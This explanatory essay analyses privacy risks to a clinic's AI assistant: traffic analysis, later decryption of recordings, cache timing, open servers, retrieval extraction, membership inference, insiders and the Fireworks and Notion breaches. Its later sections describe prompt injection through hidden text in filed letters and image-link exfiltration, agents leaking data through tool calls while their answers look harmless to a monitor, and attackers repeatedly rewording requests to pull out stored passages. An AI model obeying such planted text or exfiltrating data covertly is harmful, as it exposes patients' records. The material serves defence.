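Later work suggests that hiding the sizes alone won't be enough. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. From the traffic of the answers alone, they sorted questions into six categories with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Timing was the most informative single type of feature. The test used only categories known in advance, such as code generation and summarisation, and small models that the researchers ran themselves. Nobody has shown comparable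 accuracy in distinguishing, say, six diagnoses at a commercial provider.

iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak in the wild. That is only mildly reassuring, since an observer who merely listens leaves no trace.

The clinic can avoid most of the problem by switching streaming off, which Microsoft also suggests, but the doctor would then have to wait for the whole answer. In the tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, models typically sent a message every 19 to 52 milliseconds, so an answer of 200 tokens would take about four to ten seconds. The total length would still leak, and it can reveal something about the answer, because "no patients found" is much shorter than a list of thirty names. The clinic's supplier could pad every answer to a multiple of, say, 2,000 bytes.

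### Recording traffic to decrypt later

An observer who can't read the clinic's traffic today can store it and try to decrypt it later. This can work because TLS usually encrypts the text with AES, a symmetric cipher, and the two ends agree on the AES key over a connection that others can monitor.

A toy version of the key agreement uses the public numbers 23 and 5. The clinic picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ after division by 23, which is 8. The provider picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The clinic then raises 19 to the power 6, the provider raises 8 to the power 15, and both get a remainder of 2, their shared key. The observer has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs 6 or 15 to compute the key. With numbers this small, anyone can find them by trying every possibility. Real connections use enormous numbers, or points on an elliptic curve, and rely on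 nobody having a fast way to recover the secret numbers from the values sent.

If someone finds such a way in ten years, the recorder can use the stored 8 and 19 to compute the AES key and decrypt the conversation without breaking AES itself.

An observer could easily store the clinic's traffic. The prompts are about 10 KB each and total about 5 MB a day, or less than 2 GB a year. An observer who recorded the one transfer in which the clinic indexed its letters already has all 80,000 passages, in about 100 MB. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the US signals-intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

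A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca tells the clinic whether to worry. If data must stay secret for x years, the move to safer cryptography takes y years, and a working attack is z years away, then some recorded data will become readable too soon whenever

x + y > z

A 30-year-old's HIV test result may need to stay private for perhaps 50 years. Even if the clinic could switch to new encryption within a year, an attack that breaks the current encryption would have to be more than 51 years away for the result to stay private that long.

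### The cryptography news of autumn 2026

RSA is a public-key method whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, with the help of Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The public record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month. The AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors.

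This changes little for a clinic with up-to-date software. Servers mostly use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, and by the usual formula for the best published factoring method, a key of that size takes roughly 35 billion times as much work to factor as one of 896 bits. The current version of TLS uses RSA only to prove the server's identity, so someone who factored a provider's key could impersonate the provider from then on but could not decrypt recordings of earlier connections. Older versions also allowed the client to send the session key encrypted under the server's RSA key, and an attacker who factored that key could decrypt recordings of those connections.

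More serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

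The statement doesn't name the broken or weakened algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said that his company had received a briefing. He told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If he is right, it affects the key agreement in every TLS connection that has not yet moved to the new standards. British officials, like the American ones, see no immediate threat. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve. An attacker who records encrypted traffic now can wait for those improvements.

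McDonald and Bar Or note that experts generally consider symmetric ciphers such as AES secure against the known quantum attacks. The companies and the NSA recommend replacing public-key methods, which also suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods and not in symmetric ciphers. The encryption on the database host's disks should therefore hold, and so should any passages that the clinic encrypts with its own AES key before uploading them, unless some part of the system protects the AES key with RSA or an elliptic curve. Those passages would also stay unreadable in recordings of the clinic's traffic with the database host. Recorded prompts would become readable, because only TLS protects them in transit.

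A connection uses the new key agreement only when both ends support it, so the clinic should ask its model provider, embedding service and database host when they will support it. Nothing can protect traffic that somebody has already recorded, so the clinic could postpone any bulk transfer of letters until they do.

### Timing another customer's cache

Some outsiders use the same inference provider as the clinic. The provider responds faster when it reuses its key-value cache. If its machines read 5,000 tokens a second, the first word of an answer to the clinic's 2,500-token prompt appears after half a second, or a small fraction of that if the prompt is already cached. If customers share the cache, one of them can guess another's prompt, send it and time the reply. A fast reply means that somebody sent that text recently.

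According to McDonald and Bar Or, Zheng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this against two kinds of cache. A prefix cache matches only prompts that begin with exactly the same words. A semantic cache also matches questions with a similar meaning, so an attacker only needs to guess roughly what was asked.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) tested commercial services for this problem. The researchers sent prompts from one account, sent matching prompts from another, and used a statistical test to check whether the matching prompts got faster replies than new text did. Seven providers, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts among all their customers. The researchers also concluded from the timings that OpenAI's embedding model had the same basic design as a text generator, which the company had not disclosed. Several providers changed their systems after hearing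 of the results, so the audit is better evidence that such mistakes happen than of which providers make them now.

Shared prefix caches are hard to exploit. They usually match text in blocks of many tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block correctly before seeing any difference in response time. Each guess also enters the cache and makes a repeat of that guess fast, which leaves the attacker with one noisy measurement per guess.

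The clinic's prompts start with fixed instructions, then the question, then the passages. An attacker who knew the instructions could try a stock question with a thousand drug names and perhaps learn that the clinic had just asked about warfarin. The letters would be safe, because nobody could guess 300 tokens of a stranger's medical history word for word.

An easy defence is for the clinic to begin every prompt with the same secret random string. Other customers can't match the first block without knowing the string, while the clinic's own prompts still match one another and keep the discount. The clinic should also ask whether its provider separates different customers' caches, and avoid sharing a semantic cache with anyone else.

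### Finding an open door

Many leaks need no attack. For example, 302.ai, an aggregator that offers many companies' models through one service, left a storage bucket open. The files included business documents and private chats, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, counts more than 18 million files and describes an unprotected database open to the internet. The reports don't establish whether 302.ai had encrypted the files at rest.

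Encryption at rest would probably have made no difference. When a storage service receives a request for a file, it checks whether the sender may read the file, fetches the key, decrypts the file and sends it over TLS. An open bucket lets anyone pass that check, so the service would still have decrypted the files for any stranger who requested them.

Encryption could have protected the chats in two ways. If 302.ai had encrypted them before storing them and kept the key elsewhere, the finder would have downloaded 17.6 million unreadable files. Some storage services can also require a separate permission to use the decryption key, which an anonymous visitor would not have. In both cases, making the files public would not by itself have made the chats readable.

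The clinic's equivalent would be a database that accepts requests without a password. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, notes that most AI tools ship without authentication, including ChromaDB and Milvus, two databases for storing embeddings. Wiz set up decoy servers running popular AI software and watched what strangers did with them. Many installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Others looked for access keys, especially on decoys of LiteLLM, which passes requests on to several model providers and holds a key for each. One flaw in LiteLLM let in anyone who presented a token, even a single character.

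Decoys show that attackers are looking for databases, but not how many real ones they have found. Most attackers also seem to want computing power and keys rather than a small clinic's letters. However, someone who took the clinic's database key from its application server could download the whole collection, about 600 MB, and the host would decrypt every row on request. Disk encryption would not stop them from taking the key from the running program's memory. Attackers took LiteLLM's master key this way because no file on the disk contained it.

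### Extraction through questions

If the clinic opens its assistant to patients so that they can ask about their own treatment, every patient can type anything into a system that searches 20,000 letters. Unless the application restricts the search, a patient's question may retrieve passages about other people, and the only remaining protection is that the model may leave them out of its answer.

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an ordinary user can extract an application's documents without knowing what they are or which model and search method it uses. Each of the attacker's questions has to steer the search towards passages the attacker hasn't seen and get the model to repeat them. The attack alternates between unrelated topics, to reach new areas of the collection, and variations on passages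 it has already obtained, to find related passages. Other language models rewrite the part of the question that gets the model to repeat the passages until it works.

The researchers built test collections from the emails of the energy company Enron and from an online medical advice service. They ran the attack on four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. It worked to some extent on all 16 systems tested. It extracted 35% of the data from a system using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where every earlier attack had extracted nothing. Simple instructions not to reveal the documents stopped most of the earlier attacks but not this one. Returning only passages that closely match the question helped somewhat but made the answers worse.

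All four models are old by now, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the danger comes from the design. Once a passage is in the prompt, only the model's refusal can keep it from the user, and attackers can keep rewording their requests.

Extracting a large share of the collection takes many questions, which makes the attack easier to limit and notice. At eight passages per question, a patient would need at least 3,500 questions to see 35% of the clinic's collection, or about 4,300 if each question retrieved passages at random. By comparison, the clinic's whole staff asks 500 a day. A limit of 50 questions per patient per day would stretch the attack to almost three months and make it easy to notice. The limit would do little to protect a patient's neighbour, because someone after one person's letters needs only a few good questions.

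A much better defence is to search only the letters that the user may read. The application can identify the logged-in user and apply this restriction before the search, so that other patients' passages never reach the prompt. *AgentCrypt* (2025) takes the idea further by processing each request under the authenticated user's key. Even if a user convinces the model that they are the system administrator, the request still returns only the data that their own key allows.

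### Membership inference

An attacker who knows or suspects what a document contains may only want to confirm that it is in the collection. An insurer, for example, might suspect that the clinic treated an applicant for alcohol problems. He and colleagues review several ways to check. The simplest is to ask the model whether the text appears in its documents. Another is to compare the model's answer with the suspected text, since an answer based on the real document should resemble it more closely.

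The hardest to notice uses ordinary questions that only the suspected document would answer. Suppose the model answers such questions correctly 90% of the time if the letter is in the collection and 50% of the time if it has to guess. Nine right answers out of ten make the letter's presence

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40

times more likely than before, in terms of odds. If the insurer started with a 1% suspicion, it would now be at 29%. After twenty questions with eighteen right answers, it would be at 94%. None of the questions would look suspicious on its own. Restricting the search by user stops this attack too, as long as the insurer can't log in as the patient.

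### Differential privacy as a reply

Some collections have to answer questions from people who may not read them, such as researchers studying why patients stop taking a drug. For such collections, *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a differentially private method, DP-KSA, which works on keywords:

1. The system retrieves 80 passages and has the model answer the question 80 times, using a different passage each time.
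2. It counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word.
3. It looks for a large gap in the ranking of words. Suppose 41 answers contain "bleeding", 22 "surgery" and 19 "interaction", and the next word appears in only 6. The gap after the third word is 13.
4. It adds random noise to the gap and checks whether the result is still above 2. Changing one passage changes one answer, which can shift any count by at most 1 and the gap by at most 2, so a larger gap means that no single passage decided which words came out on top.
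5. If the check succeeds, the model answers the question once more from the three keywords alone. If it fails, the model answers without any information from the collection.

The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. Apart from a small failure probability δ, no answer can be more than e^ε times as likely with a particular passage in the collection as without it. Tang, Wang and their co-workers tested the method with δ = 10⁻⁴ on 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, a small Llama model without documents scored 21.67 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers. With DP-KSA, it scored 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8, but gained little or nothing at ε = 1. On TriviaQA, the same model scored 55.12 without documents and 56.92 at ε = 5. Larger models gained more, and one with 32 billion parameters almost matched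 ordinary retrieval at ε = 3.

The method improves accuracy by a few points, but its privacy guarantee is weak where the gain is clearest. At ε = 2, one answer can multiply the odds that a passage is in the collection by at most e^ε, or about 7, so someone who starts with even odds can become at most about 88% certain. At ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000, and the same person could become practically certain.

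The guarantee also covers only one question about one passage. Ten questions at ε = 2 can add up to ε = 20 in the worst case, which rules out almost nothing. A typical clinic letter fills four passages, and protecting all of them together multiplies ε by four. A system that published each of the 80,000 passages with a probability of 10⁻⁴ would satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁴, yet it would reveal eight complete passages per question on average. DP-KSA does not publish passages this way, but the clinic would want a much smaller δ before relying on the guarantee.

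By design, the method cannot answer the doctor's question. The doctor wants patients' names, but a name appears in only one of the 80 answers and so can never become a keyword. The method also sends more data to the inference provider. At 80 passages per question and 500 questions a day, the provider would receive up to 40,000 passages daily, half of the collection. A clinic that wants differential privacy against its users would do well to run the model on its own machines.

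### Instructions hidden in documents

An outsider can also reach the clinic's data without logging in, by writing a document that the clinic files. A language model receives its instructions, the doctor's question and the retrieved letters as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. If a letter contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it. The instruction can be in white type on a white page so that human readers don't notice it.

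The attacker's gain depends on what the application can do. The clinic's assistant only displays text, so a planted instruction could at most affect answers that draw on the letter containing it, for example by making the model leave out a patient or give false advice. To steal data, the attacker needs a way to send it out, most commonly through the display itself. *AgentCrypt* describes an email that combines hidden instructions with a link to an outside image. If the application loads such images automatically, the request for the image can carry private text to the attacker's server.

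Agents are more exposed because they act on their own, with the model calling tools such as a search engine, an email program or a database. *Silent Egress* (2026) examines agents that leak data through tool calls while their written answers look harmless. A safety check that reads only the answers misses the leak, so the researchers monitored network traffic instead. An agent can also fetch more data than was retrieved with the attacker's letter. A planted instruction in the clinic's present system shares the prompt with seven other passages, but if the model could call the search function itself, the instruction could make it retrieve the rest of the clinic's passages.

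These attacks also happen outside the laboratory. Strangers sent several of Wiz's decoys text that seems designed to make an agent run a command and quietly report back. Wiz reconstructed the wording from its effects, so the details are uncertain, but the commands did run.

The clinic can help prevent data leaks, even if the model follows instructions in a planted letter, by refusing to load links or images from generated answers and by allowing its server to contact only the three services it uses. Neither restriction stops a planted letter from distorting an answer, so the doctor still needs to check the original letter before acting on the answer.

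### What standard encryption stops

Standard encryption works against outsiders who get hold of ciphertext, such as someone tapping a cable or a thief carrying off a disk. The other outsiders send requests that the system accepts as legitimate, and it decrypts the data for them. In the clinic's grid, the single row for outside attackers is therefore too coarse:

| Outside attacker | What they can get despite standard encryption | Does standard encryption stop them? | What helps |
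|---|---|---|---|
| Network observer | Lengths and timing now; the text too, if someone breaks the key agreement later | Yes for the words, for now | Answers in one piece, padding, post-quantum key agreement |
| Fellow customer of the provider | Whether someone recently sent a guessed prompt | No | Separate caches, a secret string at the start of each prompt |
| Finder of an open server or a leaked key | Everything the server holds, in plaintext | No | Passwords, and encrypting passages before upload |
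| User of the application | Any passage the search returns | No | Searching only what the user may read, limits on questions |
| Author of a planted document | Influence over answers; data too, if the application can send it out | No | Blocking outside links and unneeded connections |

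## Why insiders matter when the data is encrypted

The finder of an unlocked database can read the clinic's letters because the system decrypts them for anyone whose request it accepts. A provider's systems accept an insider's requests from the start, so an insider can read the letters without breaking any encryption or ever seeing a key. The argument behind this has four premises and a conclusion:

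1. Encryption at rest stops people who have the stored data but cannot use the key.
2. A service that answers questions about the data has to decrypt it.
3. The service's own identity therefore has standing permission to decrypt.
4. Whoever can act as the service inherits that permission.
5. Therefore encryption at rest does not stop insiders.

The "identity" in premise 3 is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, usually called a service account. It has a credential and a list of permissions. When the clinic's database starts up, it presents its credential to the system that guards the disk key, and can then use the key for as long as it runs. It decrypts whatever a query touches, whether the query came from the clinic's application or from an administrator with a session on the same machine.

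Encryption at rest stops some insiders, such as a technician who replaces failed disks or a storage engineer who can copy raw disk images but can't use the key. It doesn't stop insiders who can act as the service.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is close to a definition, though it assumes the key is stored separately from the data. If a backup contains both the encrypted database and a configuration file with the key, anyone who obtains the backup can decrypt the data.

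Premise 2 fails for services that only store or retrieve data. A host that only stores backups never has to decrypt them. The clinic's database host could return passages that the clinic had encrypted before uploading, and with oblivious RAM it could do so without learning which passages it returned. Premise 2 holds for the language model in any ordinary design, because the model needs unencrypted text. It would fail there too if arithmetic on ciphertext were fast enough.

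Premise 3 doesn't strictly follow from premise 2. A service that has to decrypt eight passages for one question needs permission for only those passages at that moment, but designers give it permission for everything, all the time, because that is simpler. The clinic asks a question about every 58 seconds of an eight-hour day, so nobody could approve each one by hand, but a program at the clinic could release the text of the eight passages each question needs. An intruder at the host could then read only the passages that questions retrieved during the break-in, and would need weeks to see most of the collection, compared with less than a minute with standing permission. Releasing passages one question at a time therefore slows the intruder down, which helps if somebody notices the break-in.

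Premise 4 holds because computers can check a request's credentials but not the intentions behind it. An insider can copy the service's credential, run a program on the same machine, change the code that the company installs next, or use an internal tool that makes the request on their behalf. Companies can reduce these opportunities by making credentials expire after an hour or work only from certain network addresses, but a program running on the right machine still passes those checks. A trusted execution environment with remote attestation is meant to make premise 4 false. It ties the permission to one particular piece of software in sealed memory, so that an administrator of the machine can't act as that software. This works only if the hardware is secure.

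### Who can act as the service

Some insiders are merely curious. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women in 2017. According to the FTC, Ring gave its staff access to customers' videos whether or not their work required it. A curious employee at an inference provider would need only a log of prompts to read customers' data, and would never set off the planted keys in the Dragos study.

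In a more recent case, an OpenAI engineer faces federal charges over an alleged secret recording operation inside the company's headquarters, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* (October 2026). He allegedly planned it with the help of chatbots. If the charges are true, an AI company had an employee willing to break serious rules, but the alleged target was his employer, and the charges are not evidence that anyone read customers' prompts.

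Insiders can also be bribed. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff outside the United States to copy customers' records from its internal tools. The stolen data covered about 69,000 customers and included names, home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Encrypted storage made no difference because the support staff's ordinary work was to open customers' records. The tools limited the damage by masking most of the digits in social security and bank account numbers and by giving no access to passwords or to the keys that control customers' funds.

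A support engineer may need to read private text, since it is hard to find out why a search returned the wrong letter without looking at the letter. Lucidworks, which sells search software, tells customers that its service administrators potentially have access to stored data, so it limits and monitors this access. Groq, which hosts language models, may keep customers' inputs and outputs to troubleshoot failures or investigate abuse.

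People with legitimate access can also put data at risk without malice, by moving it somewhere new. In *IHIグループ健保、RIZAP委託業務が210名分の個人情報を生成AIに参照 OpenAI「モデル学習には未利用」、第三者漏えいは未確認*, 三村 (2026) describes how an employee of RIZAP, a contractor to a Japanese health insurer, let a generative AI service read the personal data of 210 people in a health-guidance programme. OpenAI said that it had not trained models on the data, and nobody has confirmed a leak to third parties. The employee worked on the customer's side, where no provider's controls apply.

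An intruder with stolen credentials can do whatever their owner could. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on a cloud environment that Uber had built for one of its suppliers, the model host Fireworks AI. On 7 October 2026, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data that Uber kept there. Uber's alerts never fired, and the reason may have been that the access looked like Fireworks' normal use of the data. Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials the day before, and it told Uber on 9 October.

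### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. The attack on Uber's data was part of a larger breach. As far as published accounts show, the intruders in that breach never needed to break any encryption.

The first intrusion lasted from 3 August to 7 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *Notion AIのチャット記録、委託先Fireworks AIへの不正アクセスで流出 認証情報の変更求める* (2026), a Japanese news report on the findings Fireworks published on 17 November. The intruder used stolen Fireworks credentials and a flaw in one of the company's services to reach some customers' model files, datasets and "secrets", the keys and tokens that customers' programs use to log in to other systems.

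The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a third-party cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on 24 October the attackers used that provider to reach the development machines and ran an unauthorised program. From there they got into part of the production systems, and Fireworks now dates the intrusion from 23 to 30 October. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

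The damage that Fireworks acknowledged grew from one bulletin to the next:

| Bulletin | What Fireworks said the intruders had reached |
|---|---|
| October | Secrets stored for evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts; no evidence of access to datasets, models or inference traffic |
| 9 November | Account and billing information as well; for a limited set of accounts, also secrets, datasets and incomplete models |
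| 17 November | Account and billing information for every account created before 30 October; some customers' datasets, models and secrets |

This pattern is common in break-ins because investigators work outwards from the first thing they find. So a customer who relaxed after reading the October bulletin did so too early.

The step from a development machine to production data illustrates premise 4. A program usually has the same access as the identity of the machine it runs on, and the outcome shows that something on those machines could reach customers' files. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists the changes made afterwards. Fireworks replaced credentials and service accounts, withdrew privileges that accounts did not need for their work, closed network paths and tightened access to storage.

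Fireworks linked the October activity to a financially motivated group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking. Greig cites Google's investigators, who have seen such thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. The group probably had no interest in anyone's documents, but it got them anyway because the same credentials gave access to both the models and the documents. An attack on the clinic's provider can therefore expose the clinic's data even if the attackers have no interest in the clinic.

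One theft also led to others. David reports that the AI coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area holding records of its coding agents' work. An attacker used the key to get in, found unredacted credentials in some of the records, and used those to plant a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's marketplace cache. Cursor served the extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. Uber, Cursor and the document-software company Notion all trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

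### What Notion told its customers

Notion's case is closest to the clinic's, because the thieves took questions and answers. Notion sells an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's own pages. Notion's Insights feature shows managers how their staff use the assistant. For this feature, Notion stored the chats and sent them to Fireworks, where a model sorted them into categories.

On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that attackers had taken a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November, too late to prevent the theft. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all. It confirmed the affected dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November, 16 days after the attackers had reached Fireworks' development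 machines.

The stolen transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. They contained everything the users had typed, all the assistant's answers, and possibly text that a user had highlighted on an open page, but not the rest of the page or any attached files. Most of the records lacked the raw results of the assistant's searches but included any passage it had quoted in an answer. For the clinic, a similar theft would expose the list of patients who bled on warfarin, but not the eight letters it was based on.

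Notion published an early notice and revised it on 12 November. In the early notice, Notion called all the transcripts "unattributable", meaning that no label showed who had written a chat or in which workspace. In the revised notice, Notion (2026) wrote that this was true "for the vast majority of impacted workspaces", so some transcripts did carry labels. Notion also first told customers who had heard nothing that they were "not affected", but later wrote only that it had not identified them as affected and was still investigating.

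Even the unlabelled chats can identify people through their text, as in "Has Mrs Okafor's bleeding stopped since we took her off warfarin?" Notion also found API keys in the transcripts. It disabled its own on 11 November and the next day reported other companies' keys to the firms that had issued them.

A clinic in the same position as Notion's customers would also have a deadline. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that European data protection law gives an organisation that must report a personal data breach 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator. The clinic would have to read its leaked chats within those three days to find out whom they concern.

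### Which data the retention promise covered

Notion says that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data, but Cornelißen quotes Notion's finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". The explanation depends on which services the promise of zero data retention (ZDR) covered, and Fireworks' pages have differed on this.

In the May 2026 version of *Zero Data Retention*, Fireworks AI promised not to log or store prompts and answers for open models unless a customer opted in. It named one interface that keeps conversations for 30 days by default and stated that all its other services followed the zero data retention (ZDR) policy. The page did not mention batch jobs, which process large files of requests cheaply. In *Secure Training*, the company promised that inference prompts and answers never reach permanent storage. Another version of the data-handling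 page, however, excludes batch jobs from ZDR because they require stored datasets. It also describes an additional setting that lets an enterprise customer's administrators reject any job that would store content.

EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, explained the zero data retention (ZDR) setting after the breach. It is off by default. Turning it on blocks new batch jobs and uploads, but customers have to delete files they have already uploaded. Qiao said ZDR is available for three services: Chat Completions (the ordinary interface for sending a prompt and receiving an answer), Nexus and serverless training. Qiao also said OpenAI, Amazon and Google treat batch jobs in much the same way. Similarly, Groq keeps batch files for 30 days unless the customer deletes them sooner, and Mistral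 AI's *Zero data retention* lists batch files among the exceptions.

Qiao's explanation suggests that Notion's transcripts were in batch files, which would suit a job like sorting many old chats. If so, the two companies may disagree more about terminology than about facts. Fireworks can say, as 杨 reports, that it has no evidence of prompts or answers leaking from its inference service, because it counts an uploaded file of prompts and answers as a dataset. Notion can say that Fireworks kept data it had promised not to keep. The people whose chats were stolen are harmed in either case, but only the contract between the companies could settle which of them is right.

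The customers had another reason to be surprised. In its description of its AI privacy practices, Notion told enterprise customers that most of its models offered zero data retention (ZDR) and kept nothing after generating a response. That promise covered requests to model providers, but not chat history or Insights, which require Notion to store conversations. The thieves obtained the customers' questions through a feature that Notion's promise didn't cover, from a supplier that had made a separate promise.

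The clinic could repeat this without noticing. Suppose its software supplier adds a report on what staff ask about most. The supplier would have to store 500 questions and answers a day, or 15,000 a month, and would probably send them to some model for sorting. The clinic's contract with its main inference provider would not apply to those stored conversations. The clinic would do better to ask the supplier which features store conversations, where the copies go, and whether the clinic can switch those features off.

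### When a court gives the order

Sometimes the insider is the company itself, acting under a legal order. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and the newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that users could extract the articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. According to OpenAI, the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and customers of its API, the interface the clinic would use, unless they had a ZDR agreement. It did not cover the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT.

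The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The effect on a customer like the clinic, without ZDR, can be worked out. OpenAI normally deleted such logs after 30 days, so at any time it would have held the last 15,000 of the clinic's prompts. Over the 136 days of the order, plus the 30 days of logs that existed when it began, that would have risen to

500 × (136 + 30) = 83,000

prompts. With passages drawn at random, they would have contained practically the whole collection. The clinic would have done nothing differently, and it wasn't a party to the case.

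A court can order a provider to hand over logs as well as preserve them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI described the sample as random consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so it would not have included a clinic's API traffic.

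Text with identifying details removed, like Notion's unlabelled transcripts, can still identify someone. Software can delete a name, a date of birth and a telephone number from a medical letter but leave "the only lighthouse keeper on the island". A protective order limits who may read the conversations and what they may do with them, but it is a legal safeguard rather than a technical one.

Encryption at rest was not an issue in this dispute because OpenAI could decrypt its own logs. The preservation order did not cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, because OpenAI was not supposed to keep their data. US courts can also forbid a provider from telling customers about some kinds of demand. It matters who holds the keys partly because a provider without a usable key can hand over only ciphertext.

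### Approvals, second signatures and logs

A cloud operator might accept these points but still think the concern is overstated, because serious providers restrict engineers' access to customers' data. Typically, an engineer has no access by default and must file a request that names the customer, the machine and the reason. Once a colleague approves it, the system issues a credential that expires after about an hour and logs what the engineer does with it.

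These controls prevent much unauthorized access. If 40 engineers have permanent access to the database server, a thief who steals any one of their credentials can get in at any time. Counting each credential separately, that is 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 usable hours a year. If the engineers instead make a total of ten approved one-hour visits a week, the figure falls to 520 hours, about 0.15% of the original total. With these controls, an employee who is curious about a neighbour also has to invent a reason and show it to a colleague, and most won't.

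The second signature also helps against a dishonest engineer. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 40 engineers independently has a 0.5% chance in a year of being willing to sell data. The chance that at least one is willing is 18%, but the chance that at least two are, so that one can approve the other's request, is 1.7%. This assumes that honest colleagues refuse every bad request. If they approve 30% of them because the stated reason sounds plausible, the chance of a theft rises to about 6.6%. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how carefully approvers check requests.

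That attention can be weak in practice. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because the engineers did not have security clearances, American "digital escorts" entered the commands for them. This put two people at every step, but some of the escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. ProPublica did not show that anyone had abused the arrangement, and Microsoft soon stopped using engineers in China for that work.

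The larger gap is that approvals apply to people, while the database decrypts letters continuously without needing approval. An intruder who runs a program on the database's machine, as the attackers did on Fireworks' development machines, gets the machine's access without filing a request. Coinbase's bribed staff didn't need special approval either, because opening records was their job. When a court orders the company to produce data, both signatories give their approval.

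Some providers let customers decide whether staff can see their content. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer's request for access waits for the customer's approval and expires if nobody gives it. Google's Access Approval is similar. The clinic should turn on such a feature if its provider has one, because the decision then rests with someone who has a reason to care. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, Lockbox doesn't cover emergencies or legal demands. It also doesn't govern what the service does while answering questions.

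A log can deter an insider, but it cannot block access. It records that an account read a row, and somebody has to read the record, understand it and act in time. In the Ring case, according to the FTC, a colleague reported the employee's behaviour, but a supervisor at first dismissed the report, saying it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's monitoring caught some of its staff opening records without a business need, and the company fired them. It learned that these incidents were part of one campaign only when the criminals, who already had the data, wrote to it.

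A log makes some thefts much easier to catch than others. The clinic's questions lead to 4,000 reads of passages on an average day. Copying the whole collection takes 80,000 reads, or twenty days' worth, which a simple alarm on volume would catch. A neighbour who wants one patient's letter needs only four reads. A reviewer who checks a random 1% of the log entries has about a 4% chance of seeing any of those four, and they would look like all the others. Yet the neighbour may do more harm to that patient than someone who copies everything.

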